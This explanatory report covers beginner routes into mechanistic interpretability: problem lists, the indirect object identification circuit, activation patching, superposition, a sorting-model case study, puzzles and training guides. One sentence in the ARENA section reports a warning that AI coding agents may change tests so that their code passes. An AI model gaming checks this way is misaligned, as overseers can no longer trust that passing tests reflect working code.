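# Beginner problem lists, quick-start guides and hackathons in mechanistic interpretability

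## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why could beginners work on it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using the network's weights and internal activations as evidence. Training sets the weights automatically, through many small adjustments that reduce prediction error, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Neel Nanda compared the work to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled file. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which studies the causal steps between input and output, from approaches that only relate inputs to outputs or measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

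From late 2022, newcomers could enter the field through published lists of problems (the best known is Nanda's "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability"), short getting-started guides, and weekend hackathons where teams do a small research project and submit a report. Readers need a few technical concepts to judge what came of these routes, and one example can illustrate most of them.

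### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is an early transformer with 12 layers. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and "Mary" is a good one.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

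Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. Attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it draws on, or "attends to", and others determine what it copies from them. MLP layers, which consist of neurons, work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For a near-identical sentence in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" just under 5%.

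Researchers usually measure performance on this task by the logit difference, logit(Mary) minus logit(John). A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the same sum for every token, so the sum cancels when one compares two tokens:

log( p(Mary) / p(John) ) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A difference of 3.5 therefore means that the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". The measure isolates the choice between the two names from the rest of the prediction, such as whether a name should come next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it because it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

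### The indirect object identification circuit

A circuit is a small set of connected model components that together carry out one identifiable task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and UC Berkeley. They called the task in the Mary and John sentence indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

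Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they sorted these 26 into seven classes. The heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. On the example sentence, the procedure works roughly as follows.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already occurred, and where.
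2. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up that signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads, late in the network, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Wang and colleagues identified three name mover heads and tested whether these heads copy names. They passed name tokens through each head's weights and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that instead lower the logit of the correct name, which they called negative name movers.

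The account is good but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harsher test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found large discrepancies. They also did not analyse the MLP layers. Still, they used the circuit to make a correct prediction. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

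In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model", which suggests how little earlier work beginners had to catch up on. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI in GPT-2 Small as its test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by the language model GPT-5 that is roughly right in outline but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

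### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether a particular attention head matters is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing what the model then fails to do. Setting the output to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead substituted an average taken over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar intact but removed the information about which name was repeated.

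A weakness of ablation is that deleting a component may disturb any of the information the activations hold. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for which the activations hold the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that it asks for a location. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another run on a slightly different input, to test whether that activation causes the behaviour.

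Here is one such experiment on the running example. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Run the clean sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save all the activations. Suppose that the logits are 18.0 for "Mary" and 14.5 for "John", a difference of +3.5.
2. Run a corrupted sentence that differs in one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". Suppose that logit(Mary) minus logit(John) comes to −3.5.
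3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one name mover head at the final token with its saved output from the clean run. Suppose that the difference rises to −1.4.
4. Express the change as a share of the whole gap: (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3.

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. In this invented example, one head restores 30% of the behaviour, which would be a strong sign that it belongs to the circuit. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for each of the 144 heads and plots the scores.

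The endpoints, at least, are realistic, since the TransformerLens notebook reports averages of +3.55 and −3.55 over eight prompts. Patching the residual stream position by position shows that all the relevant information sits at the repeated name, just before "gave", until about layer 7 and then moves to the final word. The MLP layers hardly matter, apart from the first. This agrees with the circuit, since the task is mostly to move a name from one place to another. The notebook explicitly trades rigour for speed, but it still recovers the broad outline of a result that took a research team a full paper to establish.

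People commonly misread patching results in two ways. First, they forget that patching only detects components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences above contain two names and a repetition, so the experiment cannot find the part of the model that recognises that a person's name should come next. Second, they overlook the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would conclude that neither head matters.

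### Backup heads

GPT-2 Small does have such redundancy. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name mover heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do not move the name to the output, had begun to do so. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name mover heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a backup head more generally as one that starts to imitate another head's behaviour when that other head is ablated.

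The finding is a problem especially for beginners, because ablation is likely to be the first tool they use. A small drop in performance after ablating a head may mean that the head is unimportant, or that something else in the model has compensated for its loss.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, caused the effect, and they asked whether the effect would also appear in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar pattern in factual recall, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds it across model sizes and families, though the repair is imperfect and ablation usually still has some visible effect. Backup heads explain only part of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to the negative heads, which have much less to suppress once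 the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

### Superposition

Attention heads were a fairly easy place for beginners to start. Individual neurons are harder, because many respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (separate properties of its input) than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Overlapping features interfere with one another, which a network can tolerate if few of them are active at the same time.

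Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2022 with a very small network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild the list. In the notation of Bereska and Gavves:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), loss = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

W is the matrix of weights, b is an offset, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The loss is summed over the training examples. With five features and a two-dimensional h, as the features become rarer, the network packs more of them into the two dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to split activations back into separate features, later came into wide use in response to this problem.

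### Three things people call "toy"

A complaint that beginners only studied toy models can mean quite different things, because people apply the word to three kinds of network.

An algorithmic toy model is a very small network trained from scratch on a synthetic task such as addition or sorting. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024) describes the best-known case, in which a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 by converting numbers into sines and cosines and composing them as rotations around a circle. Performance collapsed when Nanda and his co-authors ablated the parts this algorithm needs, and improved slightly when they ablated the rest. Few results in the field are as complete, because the researcher knows the right answers and the network does nothing else that could complicate the analysis. But the network exists only for the study, so nobody knows whether a finding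 applies to other networks until someone finds the same thing there. Elhage's superposition model is also an algorithmic toy model, since it learns from synthetic data.

Toy language models are transformers of one to four layers trained on ordinary text. They are too weak to be useful, but they do model real language, and at least one discovery made in them also held in much larger models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and predicts that this token will come next. Researchers first described induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. Nanda said on AXRP that he and his colleagues then found them in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

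Small pretrained models such as GPT-2 Small are real language models that anyone can download. GPT-2 Small has about 80 million parameters by TransformerLens' count, against 175 billion for GPT-3, so people understandably call it a toy, and Wang and colleagues already listed its size as a limitation in 2022. But nobody simplified it for interpretability research, and it performs many other tasks besides the one under study, so an explanation that holds up in it has passed a harder test than one that holds up in a network built for addition. This doesn't show that the explanation also holds in larger models. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

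Neel Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* describes a trade-off for beginners choosing between algorithmic models and toy language models. Algorithmic models offer the best chance of reaching a satisfying conclusion. Work on toy language models feels more like real research, but Nanda tells readers not to expect to finish anything in a weekend.

### The conditions of late 2022

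Most machine learning research at the time needed a large computing budget or a job at an organisation that had one. Interpretability research on small models did not, because other people had already paid to train the models and released the weights. Google's Colab service provided notebooks in a web browser with a free GPU, a processor that runs neural networks quickly.

TransformerLens supplied the software that beginners had lacked. Nanda's open-source library, first called EasyTransformer, loads a model in one line of code, saves all its internal activations during a run, and lets the user attach small functions that change an activation partway through. It came to offer more than 40 open-source models and demonstration notebooks that a newcomer could copy and adapt. Its stated purpose is to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. Patching every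 head in GPT-2 Small, for example, means running the model 144 times on a few short sentences, which takes minutes, so a beginner could make a mistake, notice it and try again several times in an evening.

It also helped that few circuits were well understood, because obvious next questions were still open, such as whether the IOI circuit exists in other models and whether other kinds of attention head have backups. Someone with a working knowledge of Python and a rough grasp of transformers could at least start on either question.

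Experienced supervisors were much harder to find than GPUs. The field was small, and most people who wanted to enter it had no one nearby who had done this kind of research. They needed guidance because the tools made results easy to produce and, as the backup heads show, almost as easy to misread. A written problem with a difficulty rating and some advice could give beginners a question they had some chance of answering, which a supervisor would otherwise have picked for them, but it could not replace a supervisor in checking their conclusions.

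## What do the beginner problem lists contain?

Neel Nanda published the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on 28 December 2022. The contents page for the series lists a getting-started guide, the introduction, and nine posts of problems, each on a different area of research. He wrote mainly for people new to the field who wanted somewhere to start, and he has since marked the list as out of date.

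Nanda claimed that newcomers could answer interesting questions, and he wrote the list to give specific examples. He chose the problems he thought would be easiest to make progress on and left out many directions he considered important but less concrete.

The introduction also describes two views that Nanda found among newcomers and thought were mistaken. Some think they must master many skills before they try any research. Others expect research to be easy and decide they are not cut out for it the first time they get stuck. He advised beginners to pick an exciting problem and be happy even if all they do is learn a lot, since a failed project that builds skills is still "a big win". By that standard a project could succeed without finding anything, which matters when judging what came of the list.

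### How each post works

Each post has four parts: motivation, tips, resources and problems. Nanda hoped that someone who read only the motivation sections would get a good overview of the field.

For example, *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics* (COP stands for "concrete open problems") covers what happens inside a network during training. The motivation section describes two studies, of the modular addition network and of induction heads, in which a circuit helped explain an ability that appeared suddenly. Nanda hoped that tracking circuits would help people predict such jumps, but he also gave reasons for doubt. Understanding a finished model may not require knowing how it formed, and insights about training might help people build better models faster without understanding how they work.

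Nanda's tips include saving more copies of the model early in training, when more tends to happen, and fixing the random seed so that the run is repeatable. He suggests understanding the finished model before studying how it developed. He also warns that changes look more abrupt in accuracy than in loss, so a researcher who thinks they have found a sudden jump should plot both. The resources include ten GPT-2 models from Stanford, five in each of two sizes, each with its own random seed and 600 saved checkpoints. A beginner can use these checkpoints to follow a real language model through its training.

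Nanda rated every problem for difficulty:

- **A:** a good beginner problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B:** approachable for a beginner, but a substantial project of at least several weeks. Partial progress should be much easier.
- **C:** harder or less well defined, and not recommended as a first project. It could occupy an intern for two or three months.
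- **D:** exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea. Whoever takes it on must first do a lot of work to define and plan the project.

Some problems have a range, such as B–C, because they have an easy version and a hard one. Nanda called the ratings, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses. He also starred the problems he found exciting. Most of the problems in the post on training dynamics have a star, so the stars don't narrow the choice much there.

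### The nine categories

Jay Bailey collected the problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could record existing work or say they had started on a problem. Kunvar then made a filterable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the document site Coda. The figures below come from this report's own count of the entries in the Coda version, not from Nanda.

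| Category | Kind of model | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Circuits in the wild | Small pretrained models, a few larger ones | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 |
| Algorithmic problems | Algorithmic toy models | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Algorithmic toy models and language models of several sizes | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
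| Training dynamics | All three kinds | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | Mostly toy language models and small pretrained models | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 |
| Image models | Pretrained image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithmic toy models and some larger systems | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Learned features | Toy language models and small pretrained models | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
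| **Total** | | **64** | **169** | **91** | **15** | **339** |

The total is well above the 200 in the title, partly because variants of the same question have separate numbers. Four entries, for example, begin with the question of how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two. *Card View for COP*, another page of the Coda document, has the same total for each category.

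The counts by rating are less reliable because the Coda version reduces each range to a single letter and does so inconsistently. The worst case may be the last problem on training dynamics, about a method for blending the weights of two networks. Nanda rated it C–D, but the Coda version lists it as an A, so a beginner who filtered for easy problems would have found one of the harder ones. Bailey's spreadsheet has the ranges.

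The problems on toy language models are mostly about what single neurons do, or what a model gains from an extra layer. One is to find a neuron in a one-layer model that completes a phrase, such as "ice cream" with "sundae", and to work out from the weights how it does so. This is easier with a single layer because the neuron's output adds directly to the logits, with no later layer to change it.

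In the "circuits in the wild" problems, readers study behaviours of real language models, usually GPT-2 Small. One example is how the model completes "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with "RFU". Eleven of the 38 entries extend the indirect object identification study. One of these is to check whether Stanford's models contain the same circuit, which is rated A because a beginner could reuse nearly all of the original code.

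In one of the algorithmic problems, the reader trains a tiny network on an artificial version of the Mary and John task, works out its method, and compares this with the circuit already found in GPT-2 Small. This reverses the usual approach, since researchers often build a toy model to learn about a real model they don't understand. If the tiny network's method differs from GPT-2 Small's, that is a reason to be careful about what other toy models seem to show.

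The superposition problems are harder to classify because the first 20 concern synthetic networks like Elhage's and most of the others concern trained language models. One A-rated problem is to add dropout to Elhage's model and see whether its features then line up with individual hidden units. At the other extreme, a problem on T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, comes with a warning to expect "major infrastructure pain".

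Problems on training dynamics also involve all three kinds of model. In one, a small network learns to add five-digit numbers and appears to learn each of the answer's six digits in a separate jump. The reader has to find out why.

In *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, Nanda explains that the field had no established tools and that researchers had not agreed on what counts as good evidence. Many of the problems therefore involve finding cases where a standard method fails. One A-rated problem is to find places where ablation misleads, starting with the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. Because researchers already know what those heads do, a beginner can see how ablation misleads there and then look for the same failure elsewhere.

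Image models don't fit any of the three senses of "toy". Like GPT-2 Small, most of the networks in this category are real models that other people trained. One problem is to find out whether image generators contain neurons for artistic style, such as one that responds to "in the style of Thomas Kinkade".

The reinforcement learning category covers agents that learn by trial and error to get reward. Some are algorithmic toy models, tiny networks in simple grid worlds. In one such world, the agent learns to cut down trees and, when conditions change slightly, cuts them down faster than they can grow back. Nanda asks whether a researcher could explain this behavior, and whether they could predict it in a new network from the weights alone. Neither this category nor the image model category has any A-rated problems, so someone with only a week or two had seven categories to choose from.

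Most problems in the largest category, learned features, involve looking for neurons with a recognisable meaning. Nanda had built a website, Neuroscope, that shows the text that most activates each neuron in several language models. A typical A-rated problem is to find neurons that distinguish between the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bat" (the animal or the sports equipment). This requires little programming, which helps explain why the category has 25 of the 64 A ratings.

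Algorithmic problems make up less than a tenth of the list. However, the heading "Beginner problems" appears only once in the Coda version, above seven tasks for algorithmic toy models. All seven are rated A, and the first is sorting.

### Sorting a list, from start to finish

Problem 3.1 is to train a small transformer to sort lists of a fixed length and then explain how it does so. Each example is one sequence of tokens:

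START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9

From MID onwards, the network must predict the next token at each step. The correct prediction after MID is 2, after that 2 it is 4, and so on. Which method the network has learned is an open question.

Qi and Zhong (2023) worked on this problem and variants of it at a machine learning boot camp held from 16 to 19 January 2023. Their write-up covers all the main stages of a project like this.

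A short program can generate the data for free by drawing random numbers, sorting a copy, and joining the two lists with the markers. But someone still has to decide which lists to draw, and this choice affected how well the trained model did. Qi and Zhong used lists of ten numbers. In one version the numbers ran from 0 to 9 and could repeat, and in another they ran from 0 to 14 and were all different. For the version with repeats, they first drew every number at random, and the trained model did badly on lists such as five 0s and five 1s. They then drew many of the lists from random subsets of the digits, which produces more repeats.

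It makes sense to start with the smallest network that can do the task. Qi and Zhong used one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, about 15,000 parameters. Training on 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists took around 200 seconds on a powerful GPU, most of it spent generating the lists. The model for lists without repeats sorted all 3,003 possible sets of numbers correctly. The model for lists with repeats reached 98.6% accuracy on random lists and 96.8% on the harder ones.

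Before looking inside the first of these models, a beginner can try to guess its method. The attention head is the only part that can move information between positions, so it has to do the comparing. The simplest rule would be to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written. After the model writes 2, the head should attend to the 4 and copy it to the output.

Two tables calculated from the weights show whether this guess is right. In the first, rows are numbers the model may just have written, columns are numbers in the list, and cells are attention scores. If the guess is right, scores should be high only where the column's number is larger than the row's, and highest where it is only slightly larger, so the high scores should form a triangle. The second table shows how attending to each number affects the logit of each possible answer. Its largest values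 should lie on the diagonal, because attending to a number should mainly raise that number's own logit.

Qi and Zhong found both patterns. In an invented example, after the model writes 2, the head gives a score of 12 to the 4, 8 to the 6, 3 to the 9 and −10 to the 2. The formula that turns logits into probabilities also turns these scores into shares of attention. The 4 gets about 98% of the attention and the 6 just under 2%, so the model writes 4.

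The tables are better evidence than a picture of the attention on one list, because they cover every pair of numbers. They also revealed that the head mistakenly gave a higher score to the number just written than to numbers six or more above it. This is harmless for gaps of seven or more, which can't occur because each list leaves out only five of the fifteen numbers. But a gap of exactly six occurs in 9 of the 3,003 sets, and the list with the highest loss was one of those nine, a shuffled version of 0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14. The model still sorted all nine correctly, which Qi and Zhong attribute to its having seen them in training. The match between the flaw in the tables and the list with the highest loss is a good sign that the explanation is right.

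An ablation can test the guess more directly. According to the rule, the number just written affects the next answer through the head's query vector, which determines where the head attends. If one replaces that vector with its average over all numbers, it no longer carries information about how far the sorting has got, and the output should go wrong. A more selective test is to patch in the query vector for 6 when the model has just written 2. In the example list, the model should then write 9 instead of 4. As a control, one can block attention to every number that is not larger than the one just written, which should change almost nothing. If the model still sorts correctly in the first test, or fails to in the control, the guess is wrong or incomplete.

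The rule cannot work for lists with repeats. Given 4 4 2 9, it would produce 2, 4, 9 and drop a 4. Qi and Zhong tried a version of that model whose query vector did not depend on the previous number. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%, so access to the previous number had been making the model worse.

A different method explains how a network can sort without that information. Qi and Zhong found it in another model, which sees the whole list at once and fills in every position of the sorted list separately. Call the numbers in the list aᵢ, and count positions in the sorted list from k = 0. The model gives each possible answer x a score that amounts to:

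score(x) = Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

The correct answer has the highest score. For the second-smallest number in 4 6 2 9, k is 1, and the scores are 3 for x = 2, 4 for x = 4, 3 for x = 6 and −1.5 for x = 9, so the model answers 4.

The formula works because each number in the list lowers the scores of answers larger than itself, while the last term raises the scores of larger answers, more strongly at later positions. As x increases, the score rises until more than k numbers lie below x, and then it falls. The formula also works when numbers repeat. The head produces the sum by attending about equally to nearly all the numbers. It produces the last term by attending more at later positions to the start marker, which raises the logits of larger answers.

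Qi and Zhong think their original model for lists with repeats uses a mixture of the two methods, but are not certain. It attends fairly evenly among numbers 0 to 4, as the formula requires, and shows part of the triangle among numbers 5 to 9. They suggest the "next larger number" rule is easier to start learning, and the model then fails to switch fully to the better method.

For lists without repeats, they had an answer. They could state the rule in one sentence, see it in the weights for every pair of numbers, and account for the exceptions. For lists with repeats, they had a plausible hypothesis and some evidence. High accuracy alone would not have been an answer in either case, and it can hide mistakes. The model that uses the formula sorted every list in its first tests but failed on two of a further million. In one of those failures, the input contained only a 0 and seven 9s, and the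 output included a 5.

### Puzzles with a model already trained

A beginner who attempts the sorting problem spends some time generating lists and training networks, and may discover late that a different choice would have made the analysis easier. Puzzle series avoid this by providing a trained model.

*Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects five such challenges, written to accompany the first chapter of ARENA, a course that teaches technical skills for AI safety research. Callum McDougall posted them between August 2023 and January 2024. The models in the first four challenges find the first character that occurs only once, add numbers, sort lists and calculate cumulative sums, respectively. The last involves a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The sorting challenge is similar to Nanda's problem 3.1, but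 the solver starts with a trained network.

In 2026 the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, was running a similar series called *Mech Interp Puzzles* and credited McDougall's challenges as the inspiration. Each puzzle comes with trained weights and a starter notebook that runs in a browser. In one, a model receives ten tokens drawn from ten symbols and predicts how many different symbols appear. The model might mark repeats, as the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 Small do, or it might check for each symbol separately. The solver has to find out which method it uses, if either.

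The other puzzle is to explain how a model finds the largest number in a list, which is closely related to another A-rated problem on Nanda's list. In the easier of its two variants, a one-layer model handles single digits, so a head could attend most to the largest token. In the harder one, a two-layer model handles two-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Attending to the largest token no longer works, because the 9 in 19 is larger than either digit of 42, so the model somehow has to prioritize the tens digits. The lab took a break from June to August and planned to release the next puzzle in September 2026.

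A puzzle differs from an open problem mainly in that the setter has already chosen a task, trained a network that can do it, and judged that a solver has a fair chance of explaining how the network works. When the setter also knows how the network does the task, solvers can check their explanations against that answer and find their mistakes. This is very useful for someone without a supervisor, because a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a correct one.

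An open problem may have no neat explanation. The network may use a mixture of methods, as the sorting model for lists with repeats seems to, and the researcher has to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop. They must also choose the set-up, and allowing repeats in the sorting problem completely changed the answer. A puzzle gives no practice in these decisions, and solving one is unlikely to teach the field anything new, whereas solving even a modest open problem might.

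## What do the getting-started guides tell a newcomer to do?

A problem list gives a newcomer a question but doesn't teach the skills to work on it. Nanda wrote three guides to those skills and co-wrote a fourth. In all four, he urges readers to start research before they feel ready. The guides differ in how much preparation comes first, from a little over an hour to a month.

### The early guides

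Nanda and Smith wrote their "Barebones Guide" because they thought people find the field intimidating after wildly overestimating the skills they need. The maths they recommend is mostly linear algebra. They want readers to understand that a matrix maps one vector space to another, and that a vector space has no built-in set of axes. The lack of built-in axes matters because a model's features may point in directions that don't line up with single neurons, as happens in superposition. Readers also need basic probability and enough calculus to see that backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in training, is just the chain rule.

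The programming requirements are Python, its numerical library NumPy, and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. One goal is to run a linear regression on a GPU in Colab. The hardest exercise is to write and train a tiny GPT-2. Nanda and Smith think anyone who can do this basically understands the transformer. They leave readers to pick up other skills as they go.

The getting-started guide that Nanda published in December 2022, alongside his problem list, gives a sequence of steps, each with a success criterion so that readers know when to move on. When someone asked how long the steps would take, he gave the guesses in the last column. He was extremely uncertain about them and left them out of the guide, partly because people who took longer might feel bad.

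| Step | Success criterion | Nanda's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | Write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits | 10–40 hours |
| Transformers | Write GPT-2 in a template notebook with built-in tests, without copying and pasting | 10–20 hours |
| Tools | Work through a tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 hours |
| Concepts (optional) | Read a long explainer and follow the gist of most of it | 5–20 hours |

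That adds up to between 35 and 100 hours. Nanda wanted readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models, not just reading papers.

After learning the basics, readers could build on a published paper, take a problem from the list, or read around the field. Nanda, who wrote the list, recommended building on a paper by default. He expected the list to be a less gentle introduction and recommended starting there only if the idea was actively exciting.

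A newcomer who starts from a paper loads the model it studied and tries to reproduce its claims one by one, noting which look most suspicious and where the method could break. A good first extension is to check whether the claims hold in another model. Nanda suggested that those who start from the problem list try five problems for a day or two each and keep their favourite. He also told them to pick something that felt really easy, since beginners are bad at judging difficulty.

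He thought the most common mistake among junior researchers was to invent an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that has a simple one. Before looking for a complicated circuit, they should check whether the model is only copying a word, completing a common pair of words or using an induction head.

The third guide had to fit into a weekend. Nanda wrote the *Quickstart Guide* for a January 2023 hackathon run by Apart Research, and reduced the procedure to this:

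1. Watch a one-hour video on what a transformer is.
2. Skim the TransformerLens demonstration notebook.
3. Copy it into a new Colab notebook, and don't spend time setting up software.
4. Skim the open problems and pick one.
5. Look things up when stuck.

Writing GPT-2 from scratch was now optional. He estimated that it took two to eight hours, on top of a 90-minute video. Teams could skip different material depending on their problem. Someone looking for neurons with a recognisable meaning hardly needed to know how transformers work, and a team training an algorithmic toy model could ignore tokenization. Looking for the indirect object identification circuit in another model also required less detailed knowledge.

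Toy models of superposition had an especially low bar for entry. But Nanda warned that it was easy to find something cool in them that wasn't relevant to real models, and that a principled project there took a lot more skill. The drawback is that the least prepared newcomers could most easily start on questions where it is hard to tell whether an answer matters.

### Practice with ARENA

Most of the coding exercises that Nanda's guides recommend come from Callum McDougall. Nanda added McDougall's early tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads to the 2022 guide. The ARENA course now includes a much larger set of free exercises.

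In a typical exercise, the student reads an explanation, writes the missing body of a function, and runs a test to check that the function behaves as expected. Many exercise sets are guided replications of a paper. The tests catch programming mistakes immediately, but there is no such test for the conclusion of an original experiment.

ARENA also teaches the material in person. Its eighth course ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and 26 people completed it. One week covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability, including indirect object identification, superposition and sparse autoencoders. ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to just over 6 for mechanistic interpretability, and from 4.3 to 7.9 for identifying circuits. They guessed that learning the five-week course on their own would have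 taken about 9.6 weeks.

These are self-ratings from a group selected from 571 applications, so they are weak evidence of what a typical newcomer gains from the exercises. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. People who use the same free exercises at home have to provide their own structure and motivation.

*New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026) announces eight new exercise sets, each taking one or two days. One covers linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Another covers attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. Others cover misaligned behaviour and models that reason step by step before answering.

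McDougall also changed his advice on AI assistance. ARENA used to recommend that students complete the exercises without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because writing out operations such as the matrix multiplications in attention builds understanding. He now leans towards using language models to get through the material faster and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He still sees advantages in ARENA's material over giving an AI coding agent a paper and asking it to replicate the results. ARENA's notebooks are tested, its explanations put each method in context, and some exercises show how this kind of research goes wrong. He warns that AI agents write decent first drafts but may change the tests on later attempts so that their code passes.

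### The 2025 guide

*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) is much longer than the early guides and puts more emphasis on how to do research. Nanda divides the process into three stages.

**Learning the basics** should take at most a month, which Nanda counts as about 200 working hours. He tells readers to write a transformer from scratch and to learn four techniques well enough to code them, with help, on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small. The techniques are activation patching, linear probes, using an existing sparse autoencoder, and examining the texts that most activate a neuron or feature. Readers should skim most papers and read at least one carefully. Nanda says they shouldn't expect to feel finished and should move on anyway.

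**Mini-projects** come next, for two to four weeks. Each takes one to five days, and the newcomer should expect to throw it away. Afterwards they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what they would change.

Full projects start as sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the researcher switches to something else by default, unless the project looks really promising. Projects that continue become longer, and the researcher writes them up in public.

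The reason for this order is that people learn a skill faster when they find out sooner whether they did it well. Nanda groups research skills by how long that takes:

- **Minutes to hours:** writing, running and debugging an experiment, and interpreting its result.
- **Days:** understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- **Weeks:** deciding which experiment to do next, when to abandon a direction, and which ideas are bad without trying them.
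- **Months:** coming up with good research ideas.

Getting-started guides advise beginners to work first on the skills that are faster to learn and take shortcuts on the slower ones. Coming up with good research ideas takes the longest to learn, so beginners can get an idea from a mentor or make a small extension to an existing paper.

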